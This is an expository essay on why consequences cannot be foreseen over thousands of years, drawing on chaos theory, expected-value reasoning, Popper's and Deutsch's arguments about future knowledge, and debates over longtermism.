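# The Limits of Foreseeing Consequences Over Thousands of Years

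## What it means to foresee consequences over thousands of years

Long-range foresight means working out what an act will lead to over a very long planning horizon, the period over which a plan tries to account for consequences. Horizons of a thousand years or more raise problems that a ten-year plan does not. Around the year 1000, for example, Chinese armies had gunpowder and used it mostly to set things alight. A well-informed official of the time who wanted to foresee its consequences over a thousand years would have had to work out how it would affect the world of today.

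Someone making gunpowder a thousand years ago could have predicted that rival armies would copy it and that someone would find a stronger mixture. He could hardly have predicted that cannon would bring down castle walls or that miners would blast tunnels with it. Even with an accurate description of the twenty-first century, he would not have known which parts of it to credit to gunpowder, because he would also have needed the history of the same thousand years without it. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) asked his audience what an educated person of the sixteenth century would have predicted about 2019. That gap is only about 500 years, and Tarsney was speaking to people who hope to influence the world over thousands or millions of years.

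### Predicting the world, the difference and its value

The gunpowder question mixes three tasks: predicting the state of the world at some date, predicting the difference a particular act makes to it, and judging whether that difference is good. People can succeed at any one while failing at the others.

The state of the world is sometimes easy to predict far into the future. The Sun will still be shining in a thousand years. According to Farsight's *the prediction problem*, geologists can predict with some accuracy where the continents will lie in 80 million years, and predictions of the Earth's climate at that time seem more reliable than predictions for 5 million years ahead, so accuracy does not always fall with time. But these predictions don't help anyone choose between actions. The Sun will shine whether or not a government passes a given law, and a forecast that is the same under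 every option gives no reason to prefer any of them.

An act's effect can be predictable even when almost nothing else about the future is. Tarsney imagines carving his initials deep into a rock in an empty field. He can perhaps predict that they will still be there in a thousand years, and that the rock would otherwise have been blank, without knowing who will live nearby or what language they will speak. The prediction works because nobody has a motive to remove initials that do not matter. Tarsney suspects that, more generally, the features of the future most worth changing may be among the hardest to predict. If people can influence something and care about it, others will try to influence it too, and their efforts are hard to predict when few people have worked on it so far. He offered this as a hunch that, to his knowledge, nobody had examined rigorously. Important things can still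 be predictable when everyone already attends to them. Tarsney is confident, for example, that humanity will not die out by forgetting to drink water.

For acts that do matter, predicting the difference they make means predicting two histories, one with the act and one without. Only one of them will happen, so nobody can compare the two in a controlled trial. In the discussion after Tarsney's talk, the moderator, Nathan Labenz, mentioned that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, had resorted to the video game *Civilization*, where a researcher can run the alternative history.

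Someone can correctly predict that an act will make a large difference without knowing whether that difference will be good. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, traces the effects of deciding to drive on a given day. The extra car delays or speeds up other journeys by a few seconds. Eventually one of those changes shifts the moment at which a couple conceives, so a different sperm fertilises the egg, and a different child grows up to alter other conceptions in turn. A driver can therefore be fairly sure that her trip will affect who is alive in a thousand years, but she has no idea whether the world will be better with those people in it rather than others. People can also know which outcome is better without being able to predict which actions would lead to it. Most people would agree that a thousand years without famine is better than a thousand years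 with it, but a farm minister can't work out from that what to do this year.

Lack of foresight is also different from lack of power. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney describes a "control challenge", according to which people could do little to improve the far future even with the best possible information. Arguments about the limits of foresight belong instead to his "epistemic challenge", according to which acts with large and lasting benefits may well exist, but nobody can tell them apart from acts that do harm or do nothing.

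### Known, unknown and unknowable

Forecasters may know about some of the gaps in a forecast and be unaware of others. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, told a news briefing that besides known unknowns there are unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) points out that engineers had been familiar with this distinction since the 1950s.

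A known unknown is a question that people can state but cannot answer, such as how many people will be alive in the year 3000. We know that the answer is a number, that it could be zero, and that some numbers are more plausible than others.

An unknown unknown is a possibility that has not occurred to the people making the plan, though further thought or research might uncover it. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists did not work out until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Faulkner and colleagues have a smaller example. A gambler who knows only European roulette sits down at an American wheel, which has an extra pocket marked 00. Suppose he gives each of the 37 pockets he knows one chance in 37. His probabilities add up to one, and 00 gets nothing. Checking the arithmetic will not help him, since the error lies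 in the list of outcomes. (Strictly, Faulkner and colleagues reserve "unknown unknown" for a question that never occurs to someone, and treat 00 as an unimagined answer to a question the gambler did ask. Either way the possibility never receives a probability.)

Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, argues that many, perhaps most, of the surprises that derail projects were knowable in advance. Often someone on the project knew the crucial fact, but it never reached the people in charge. Browning recommends a systematic search that pairs each of six parts of a project, such as its goals and its tools, with each of six conditions that make surprises more likely, such as complexity and rapid change. This gives 36 places to look. One reader objected that events tend to look foreseeable once they have happened. Browning acknowledged this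 danger but replied that in many cases people had known at the time. That reply is fair for projects, but it is less reassuring over a thousand years, because nobody may know the missing fact.

An unknowable unknown is a possibility that no one alive could conceive, for instance because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet discovered. No planner in the year 1000 could have conceived of computing, and no checklist or interview would have revealed it. Tarsney gives the example of someone in 1800 trying to shape the long run without evolutionary theory or computing. Evolution is the less clear case, because Erasmus Darwin had published speculations about common ancestry in the 1790s and an unusually well-read planner might have had an inkling. The boundary between what research could and could not uncover is blurred. Edge's *The Unknown and The Unknowable* reports the mathematician Ralph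 Gomory's related division of science into the known, the unknown and the unknowable. For a planner, though, what is unknowable always depends on the date, because later discoveries can make it conceivable.

The essay *How can we know unknown unknowns?* observes that people can identify present unknown unknowns only in somebody else, not in themselves. Examples that concern everyone therefore come from the past, and there is no way to count the unknown unknowns that remain.

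### Expected value and longtermism

Not knowing what will happen does not by itself prevent a reasoned choice. The standard tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose a flood barrier has a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives some centuries from now and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. Its expected value, in lives saved, is

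$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 + 0.99 \times 0 = 100.$$

The barrier, with its 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives, has a higher expected number of lives saved than a clinic that would save 50 for certain at the same cost, although the barrier will very probably achieve nothing. This holds even if the 1 per cent estimate is too high, as long as the true chance is above 0.5 per cent, since 0.005 × 10,000 is 50.

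The trouble is that the sum covers only the outcomes on the list. Suppose the planner has overlooked a 0.1 per cent chance that people crowd into the land behind the barrier and it then collapses, killing 200,000 of them. With that outcome included, the expected value becomes

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 - 0.001 \times 200{,}000 = -100,$$

and a possibility with odds of one in a thousand has reversed the verdict. One reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so that in expectation they come to zero and the planner can ignore them. 80,000 Hours' *Cluelessness*, an article from an organisation that gives career advice, calls this move "initially attractive". Whether ignorance really justifies so even a balance is a large part of the later dispute.

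Arguments for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do, also usually rely on expected value. Tarsney takes "far future" to mean more than 1,000 years from now. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with the years that may still come, and Tarsney notes that even a civilisation that never left the Earth could last some 500 million years before the Sun made the planet too hot. If so much lies ahead, a small chance of improving it can outweigh a guaranteed benefit now, just as the barrier outweighed the clinic. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper distinguishes an axiological version of longtermism, about the value of our actions, from a deontic one, about what we should do.

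Longtermism requires less foresight than it may seem to. The "ought" in Tarsney's definition depends on the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, given her limited ability to reason, not on what will actually happen. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choice situations. A longtermist can therefore admit that the driver has no idea what her trip will lead to. The view requires only that, in some important choices, the evidence favours one option because of its distant effects.

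### Moore's argument of 1903

Doubts about such reasoning long predate the word "longtermism". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that no one who considers effects rationally would base a choice on a forecast that went "beyond a few centuries at most".

Moore held that the effects of an act count throughout an infinite future, and that an act may leave the universe permanently different from what it would have been. But we know enough about causes to predict effects for only a comparatively short time. Anyone who calls one act even probably better than another must therefore assume that the effects beyond that point will not generally make it the worse one. Moore called this a "large postulate" and suggested how someone might defend it. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are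 the same whichever act a person chose, and the effects of the act become trifling changes spread over a wide area. In most cases, he thought, the choice will make no difference a hundred years later. He said this still had to be proved, and that without such a proof we have no rational ground for calling any act even probably right.

Moore's remark about centuries no longer describes how people choose. An essay published by Edge points out that governments now require radioactive waste sites to stay secure for ten thousand years. Setting such a requirement is not the same as foreseeing that a site will meet it, and Moore's demand for a justification still stands. Tarsney reads the passage as a concise statement of the epistemic challenge to longtermism, while noting that Moore had a different purpose. Moore's argument also applies beyond longtermism. If the distant effects of an act are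 both weighty and unknown, they weaken the case for the clinic as much as the case for the barrier, because the clinic has distant effects too.

### Full foresight and useful foresight

Two claims about foresight over thousands of years are easy to confuse. The modest claim is that nobody can know all the important consequences of an act over that time. The strong claim is that nobody can know enough about those consequences, even as rough odds, to have a reason for preferring one act to another. The modest claim does not imply the strong one. An insurer, for example, cannot foresee when a particular customer will die but still sets premiums that keep the company solvent. The comparison is limited because insurers learn from millions of past deaths, while a thousand-year plan runs only once.

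Few people would contest the modest claim. The dispute over the strong one is about how much we can still foresee when we can't foresee everything, and whether that is enough to act on.

Two arguments directly support the modest claim. The first is based on complexity. Possibilities multiply with every step into the future, and in chaotic systems, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. The second is based on future knowledge, which shapes the course of history and which nobody can predict in detail without already having it.

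Some philosophers defend cluelessness, the view that we have no justified opinion about which of two acts has the better total consequences. Others point to unawareness, which means not having conceived of some outcomes at all, and argue that no assignment of probabilities can make up for the missing outcomes. A less radical position is that distant effects are too faint or uncertain to outweigh near ones, so near-term reasons should decide. Many longtermists answer that a few outcomes, such as human extinction or the permanent entrenchment of one form of rule, would last so long that influencing the next century is enough to influence the next ten thousand years. Some planners accept deep ignorance about the far future and look for measures that would do well across many futures, such as better institutions or money held in trust for people who will know more.

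## The argument that complexity prevents full foresight

The complexity argument has two parts: errors that grow and possibilities that multiply.

### Small errors that grow

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, studied three highly simplified equations for a layer of fluid warmed from below. The equations contain nothing random, and each state determines the next. He started a computer simulation with the fluid close to rest. Until about step 1,650, the flow swung back and forth regularly, and the swings slowly grew. After that, it reversed direction at irregular intervals.

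To see why, Lorenz looked at the successive peaks of one variable. Each peak almost exactly determined the next, and he replaced the relation with a simpler rule for numbers between zero and one. The rule doubles any number below one half. If the number is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. If we start one sequence at 0.3 and another at 0.301, they reach 0.4 and 0.528 after seven steps, because the gap of 0.001 has doubled at every step. After nine steps they are at 0.4 and 0.112, and knowing one no longer helps us estimate the other.

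Lorenz concluded that two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" may evolve into considerably different ones. Since nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, no method can precisely forecast the sufficiently distant future. He did not know how distant that was, and wrote that for the real atmosphere it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the usual estimate. In a chaotic system a small initial error δ grows after a time t to roughly δ multiplied by e to the power λt. The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster will tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

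$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right).$$

Here T is the prediction horizon, or how long the forecast stays usable, and ln is the natural logarithm. The errors δ and Δ are in the same units. The rate of error growth, λ, is called the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, the time it takes an error to grow by a factor of about 2.72.

As an illustration, take a system whose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is a thousandth of what is tolerable, the horizon is

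$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{0.35} \approx 20 \text{ days}.$$

Measuring a million times more accurately extends the horizon by only 40 days, to about 60 days. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani describe the horizon's dependence on the initial error as "logarithmically weak" in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*. Over a 1,000-year forecast, the error would double about 182,600 times, so the initial error would have to be about 10 to the power of minus 55,000 times the tolerable error.

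The two-day doubling time is plausible for weather. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that large computer models of the atmosphere generally gave doubling times of two to four days. At four days the exponent would be about minus 27,500, and the required precision would still be unattainable.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path much further.

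The formula is only a rough guide. Boffetta and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov exponent strictly describes infinitely small errors followed for an infinite time. Real errors grow faster in some situations than in others, and their growth slows as they approach the error of a random guess. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives a common rule that meaningful prediction ends after two or three Lyapunov times. By then an error has grown to only about 7 to 20 times its initial size, so the rule is stricter than the illustration, whose 20 days are almost seven Lyapunov times.

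### A horizon that better measurement cannot extend

In the 1963 model, a forecaster with precise enough measurements could in principle see as far ahead as she liked. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that some fluids do not allow even this. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the idea with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the model forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets it represent smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and an endless series of halvings gives

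$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Only a measurement with no error at all could take the forecast past day 14.

Nobody knows whether real fluids have this property. Palmer notes that mathematicians have not proved it for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *The real butterfly effect* (2014), which he wrote with Döring and Seregin, describes the effect as intermittent in the atmosphere, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* leaves open the possibility of forecasts beyond two weeks. The dispute hardly matters for a thousand-year plan, because a horizon that requires an error of 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ is unattainable either way.

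Some meteorologists also reject the popular story that a butterfly in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas. In *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that molecular dissipation, which turns tiny motions of the air into heat, would wipe out so small a disturbance. If they are right, some acts have no lasting effects, which is roughly what Moore hoped for. But measurement errors would still limit forecasts, because they are far larger than the disturbance a butterfly makes.

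### Possibilities that multiply

The second part of the argument does not depend on measurement error. Suppose, again as an illustration, that history reaches one turning point a year and that each can go two ways. A king dies young or lives, for example. After ten years there are 1,024 possible histories. After 1,000 years there are

$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}.$$

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could list these histories, let alone work out the value of each.

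Boffetta and colleagues distinguish all the possible sequences of events from the smaller set that has almost all the probability. If one outcome at each turning point has a 90 per cent chance, the smaller set contains about 10 to the power of 141 sequences. That is vastly fewer than the number possible, but still far too many to go through.

A better reply is that many different histories may have the same outcome. If a total starts at zero and each turning point raises or lowers it by one, with even odds, the 10 to the power of 301 histories end at only 1,001 different totals, and about 95 per cent of them end between −62 and 62. A forecaster who has no idea which history will occur can therefore still predict the total's likely range.

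This works because no turning point affects the odds at any other. When early events change later odds, the result can be quite different. A standard example in probability theory starts with one red and one black ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls barely moves. But at the start it was equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all, and the first few draws largely decided where. How much people can foresee therefore depends on whether the branches converge as well as on how many there are, and the case for foreseeing some lasting outcomes depends on finding places where they do converge.

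### Slow systems and predictable averages

A chaotic system can be predictable for thousands of years if errors in the prediction grow slowly enough. According to *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024), numerical experiments give the orbits of the inner planets a Lyapunov time of about 5 to 7 million years. With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, chaos enlarges an error by only about 0.02 per cent over a thousand years.

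Accurate prediction of the planets' motions fails only after a few tens of millions of years, according to Laskar's *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). Zeebe's *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) cites a calculation in which an error of one centimetre grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 90 to 150 million years. At 500 million years, astronomers face the same obstacle as the weather forecaster in the illustration. Batygin and Laughlin calculate in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) that an initial error of about 10⁻⁴² metres would shift the Earth's position by 150 metres over that time. But the shape of an orbit can stay stable long after the planet's position along it has become unpredictable, as *Diffusion as a Signature of Chaos* (2025) notes.

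The important quantity is therefore the number of Lyapunov times a plan has to cover. A thousand years is a tiny fraction of one Lyapunov time for the planets and well over a hundred thousand for the weather in the illustration. Nobody knows the figure for human societies.

Averages can also remain predictable when particular events no longer are. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day 50 years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment and climate as the statistics of its states over a long period. He suggested that forecasters might be able to predict annual averages two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Some features can be predicted even further ahead. Lorenz wrote that forecasters would almost surely be right to predict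 that the next ice age will not begin within a century.

Having many interacting parts does not always make a system harder to predict. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in equations for two-dimensional flow, interactions among many parts can make the large-scale motion more predictable. This result concerns a simplified fluid, but it counts against assuming that a system is unpredictable just because it is complex.

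Predictable averages help a planner only if her choice affects them. Lorenz tested for chaos by running a model twice from nearly identical states, and a planner makes much the same comparison when she considers the world with and without some act. Beyond the prediction horizon, the two runs differ as much as two states picked at random, so she cannot say which particular events her act will cause.

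Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first describes how the climate will change over time, and the second describes how it would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. A planner needs the second kind, which does not require forecasting any particular storm. Such predictions work when an act makes a lasting change to the conditions that govern the averages.

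Even averages may depend on chance. Lorenz described "intransitive" systems, which have two or more possible climates, and in which chance may determine which one prevails forever. He did not know whether the Earth's climate was intransitive. Averages can also be chaotic. *When Stabilizing Feedbacks Wreak Havoc in Habitable Planets* (2026) found a chaotic climate in an idealised model of a planet near its freezing point, with a Lyapunov time of about 25,000 to 33,000 years. The climate stayed within bounds, but its detailed course became increasingly hard to predict beyond several tens of thousands of years. In that model, chaos would have little effect on the accuracy of a thousand-year climate forecast but would greatly reduce that of a hundred-thousand-year one.

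Forecasters who can't predict a particular event can often still estimate its odds. Palmer describes how meteorologists typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to judge how much to trust them. Relief agencies now send food and medicine ahead of a storm when its probability passes a threshold they set in advance. But meteorologists have a model of the atmosphere they can check every day, and nobody has anything similar for a thousand years of human history.

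### Forecasts that change what people do

Societies pose a problem that weather and planets do not, because people hear forecasts and respond to them. Boffetta and colleagues assume an observer outside the system to avoid the problem of self-prediction, but an economist or a general is part of the system being predicted.

A public forecast can turn out false because people react to it. Suppose an intelligence service announces that the enemy will attack through the northern pass. The defenders move north, so the enemy attacks through the southern pass. If the service had announced the southern pass, the enemy would have attacked through the northern one. Neither announcement could have come true, even though the enemy follows a simple rule that the service understands perfectly, so more data would not have helped. Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem, but a thousand-year plan is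 hard to keep secret from the generations who have to carry it out.

Responses to expectations can also make behaviour easier to predict. Drivers in a country keep to one side of the road because each expects the others to do so, which makes traffic far more regular. But a forecaster still needs to know how people will respond to her forecast, and for a forecast spanning a thousand years, most of those people have not been born.

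### Whether societies are chaotic in the features that matter

Tarsney applies the idea of chaos to human affairs only conditionally. He writes that if the features of societies that determine the long-term effects of our actions are extremely sensitive to initial conditions, our inability to measure the present exactly may defeat any attempt to influence the far future predictably. He cites Pierson (2000) and Martin and colleagues (2016) for discussions of such sensitivity, but does not claim to have shown that societies have it.

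Tetlock is more confident. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, which Tarsney quotes, he writes that forecasters cannot predict anything in geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He attributes this to "the butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems" and reports that experts' accuracy in his own research declined toward chance five years out. Tarsney, drawing on a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, replies that Tetlock may be too pessimistic about his own data, since accuracy remained significantly above chance.

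The data do not show that experts know nothing about events more than five years away, or that foresight lasts for centuries, which would require an enormous extrapolation from five years to a thousand.

Even if accuracy had fallen to chance, chaos would be only one possible explanation. Forecasters may have had poor theories or missed facts they could have found. Random shocks may also have added up. In the example of the total that rises or falls by one, the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a forecast four times as long has about twice the error. That forecast gets worse with time even though nothing in the system amplifies small differences. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting points lead to very different results.

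Meteorologists can test this claim by running a good model twice from slightly different starting conditions. Lorenz also suggested a test without a model, in which observers wait for two states of the atmosphere that their instruments cannot tell apart and compare the weather that follows. Historians cannot run either test because they have no equations for society that anyone would trust over centuries, and no two moments in history are alike enough to compare. Without a measured rate of error growth, they cannot use the horizon formula to calculate how far ahead human affairs can be predicted.

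The best evidence that human affairs are sensitive to small changes comes from who gets born. As the example of the driver showed, even a short car trip can change the identities of people in the distant future. It is less clear how much else depends on those identities. If a different child had been born in Napoleon's place, France would presumably still have had a revolution in 1789, when he was 19, but Europe might not have had the wars that he later led. Features of society that depend on particular rulers or inventors may be about as unpredictable as the people themselves, while those that depend on what almost any group of people would do, such as growing food, may remain predictable for much longer. It is much harder to say which kind of feature a form of government or a set of moral values is.

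## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Better measurement would not remove the difficulty of predicting inventions and discoveries. A forecaster who worked out exactly what a future scientist would discover would already have made the discovery herself. The philosopher Karl Popper used this observation to argue that the course of history cannot be predicted.

### Popper's five steps

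Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social scientists can find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the stages still to come. Marxism was his best-known example. He had worked out his main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted it in five steps:

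1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions.
5. Historicists therefore have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

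The argument depends mainly on its second step, which Popper supported by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

The third step holds only for the parts of history that new knowledge affects, and Popper accepted this. He wrote that economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. According to an article in Mises Wire, some defenders of Marx say he described tendencies rather than inevitable stages. If they are right, the argument does not apply to his theory.

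### Can a predictor predict its own results?

Popper did not consider his remark about today and tomorrow a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation at noon tomorrow, and someone wants the answer today. The computer could try to simulate everything it will do before noon. If the simulation finishes today, the computer has reached the result sooner rather than predicted a later one. A simulation that takes as long as the calculation would give the prediction too late to be useful.

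Popper had published three more technical arguments in 1950. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) find them not fully convincing and suggest that Popper seemed to admit as much. Two of the arguments rely on the difficulty a physical predictor has in holding enough information about itself, including about its own act of describing. The other uses Gödel's theorem to construct a mathematical question about a computer's own information, and concludes that the computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer the question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse mathematical questions and print an error message, and could easily predict that it would do so.

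They offer a simpler proof, which works like the example of the enemy at the mountain pass. If a voter sees every prediction of her vote and always does the opposite, no predictor that has to announce its answer can be right, however much information it has.

This proof is sound, but it applies only to people who defy forecasts, so it does not establish Popper's second step. A scientist who hears an accurate prediction of her next discovery has no need to defy it, because the prediction has given her the discovery. Planners need only the simpler point that every forecaster belongs to the society whose knowledge is growing, so anything she works out about a future idea is already present knowledge.

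### Russian roulette and prophecy

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, extended the argument from predictions to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A man playing Russian roulette cannot predict whether the gun will fire, but he knows the possible outcomes and, if everyone follows the rules, their probabilities. But for the future of civilisation, Deutsch writes, "the possible outcomes are not yet known, let alone their probabilities", because people have yet to create the knowledge that will affect it (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*).

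A discovery can depend on concepts that did not exist when the question was first asked. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that a certain family of equations had no solutions in positive whole numbers. Whether he was right was a known unknown, because mathematicians could state the question and its two possible answers. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 using modular forms, a kind of function that mathematicians did not study until the nineteenth century. The content of that proof was an unknowable unknown in 1637, because nobody had the concepts to describe such a proof, and so nobody could have considered it and judged it unlikely.

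Zender notes in *The Unknowable Future* that Deutsch uses "prediction" for a conclusion drawn from a good explanation and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. Predictions can fail too. Deutsch told Walker in an interview in *Against Bayesianism* that astronomers' predictions of the orbit of Mars will be correct only if nothing intervenes, and that people might one day learn to move the planet and want to do so.

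Well-informed people make prophecies too. The physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that scientists had discovered the more important fundamental laws of physics. Quantum theory began in 1900 and relativity in 1905. Deutsch also accuses Thomas Malthus of "blind prophecy" for concluding that population was bound to outrun food production. Malthus knew nothing of artificial fertiliser, but he did have an explanation that looked good at the time. Deutsch's distinction is much easier to apply to forecasts that have already failed than to new ones.

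### What a forecaster could have known about fossil fuels

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. People had burned coal for centuries, but such engines would let them dig and burn far more of it. A well-informed observer could have foreseen that mines would go deeper, coal would replace wood in more uses, and cities would become smokier. John Evelyn had already complained about London's coal smoke in 1661. With more effort the observer might have thought of steamships, since Denis Papin had suggested in 1690 that steam could drive a boat. An observer who had not thought of them could have discovered this unknown unknown by searching existing writings.

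The observer of 1712 could not have foreseen that carbon dioxide from coal would warm the planet. Joseph Black did not identify the gas until the 1750s, and William Herschel did not discover infrared radiation until 1800. Eunice Foote and John Tyndall did their experiments on carbon dioxide and heat in the 1850s, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by about five or six degrees Celsius. The observer might have said that so much burning could do something to the air, but he would not have known whether to expect warming or cooling, or how much coal was too much. Yet warming may well be the longest-lasting effect of coal, because some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years.

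Deutsch told Walker that someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could provide useful energy. If she had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, she might have predicted that it would replace much of the coal by the middle of the century, so that carbon dioxide would not build up. She would have been wrong, Deutsch says, because she could not have known that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy. Cost and accidents also held nuclear power back, but the example still shows that knowing one true fact about the future can make a forecast worse. The missing knowledge need not be scientific. Deutsch includes moral and political ideas, which over a thousand years may change what people count as a benefit.

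### What the argument leaves predictable

Popper's second step rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but people have sometimes predicted what an invention would do without knowing how it would work. H. G. Wells, who followed atomic physics, described "atomic bombs" in a novel he wrote in 1913, 25 years before the discovery of nuclear fission. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after the discovery of the neutron. Both men relied on recent physics, which let them anticipate the technology by a few decades at most, and nobody could have done the same in 1712.

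Dmitri Mendeleev went further and predicted the properties of several undiscovered elements from gaps in his periodic table. A defender of Popper can answer that the discovery was the table, and that Mendeleev was only working out its consequences. That seems right, but if every successful prediction counts as the consequence of something already known, the second step becomes true by definition, and we can no longer use it to judge how much of the future people can predict.

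The rate of progress may also be easier to predict than its content. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double about every two years, and for several decades it roughly did, although he could not have described the inventions that made this possible. The forecast partly fulfilled itself, because chip makers used it as a target. Over a thousand years, the same rate would give 500 doublings, an increase by a factor of more than 10^150, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The trend must therefore end, but a planner cannot work out from it when that will happen or what people will do with the chips.

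Physical laws limit what any discovery could make possible, so a forecaster can be confident that nobody in the year 3000 will have a machine that produces energy from nothing. Deutsch himself allows for such limits when he holds that, given the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid. But scientists can be mistaken about the limits. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote that the Sun could not go on warming the Earth for many million years longer unless it had some source of heat then unknown. That source turned out to be nuclear fusion, which should keep the Sun shining for billions of years. Thomson's error would not have mattered to a thousand-year plan, since the Sun would still be shining on either view.

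Some outcomes depend little on new knowledge, or stop it from growing. Deutsch told Walker that people in a static society can make predictions that hold for as long as the society survives. If an unchanging empire will last 400 years, someone living halfway through that period could correctly predict which diseases her great-great-grandchildren will suffer from. In a society that keeps learning, survival itself makes the future unpredictable. Human extinction is a more extreme case, because no later human discovery could undo it. Earlier discoveries could still prevent it, so a forecaster may know that extinction would last without knowing how likely it is.

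### The dispute over longtermism

In 2020 Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning, used Popper's argument in a reply to Greaves and MacAskill's paper. He posted the reply, *A case against strong longtermism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with limited resources. In the full essay, Masrani (2020) warned that people could use longtermist reasoning to squash funding for any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers". He also objected that longtermists assign probabilities to a history that depends on future knowledge. He argued that someone in the year 1200 could not have assigned even a low probability to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because she could not have conceived of it.

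MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, replied that people often predict better than chance even when the outcome depends on facts they do not know. For example, we can often guess what a friend will do without knowing everything the friend knows. He did not claim to have shown that this works over very long periods. He thought it very likely that people could predict the features of the far future that matter for decisions at least slightly better than chance, but also thought their accuracy might fall so low that they should focus on near-term effects.

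Other participants pointed to climate policy. The harm that warming does by 2100 will depend on batteries, new sources of energy and political choices that nobody can predict in detail, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore warming. Governments can compare what is likely to happen with and without a given cut in emissions, which is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. The analogy with climate policy helps longtermists only up to a point, because climate scientists have measurements of the warming so far and a tested theory of its cause, whereas for many of the risks that concern longtermists there is much less to measure.

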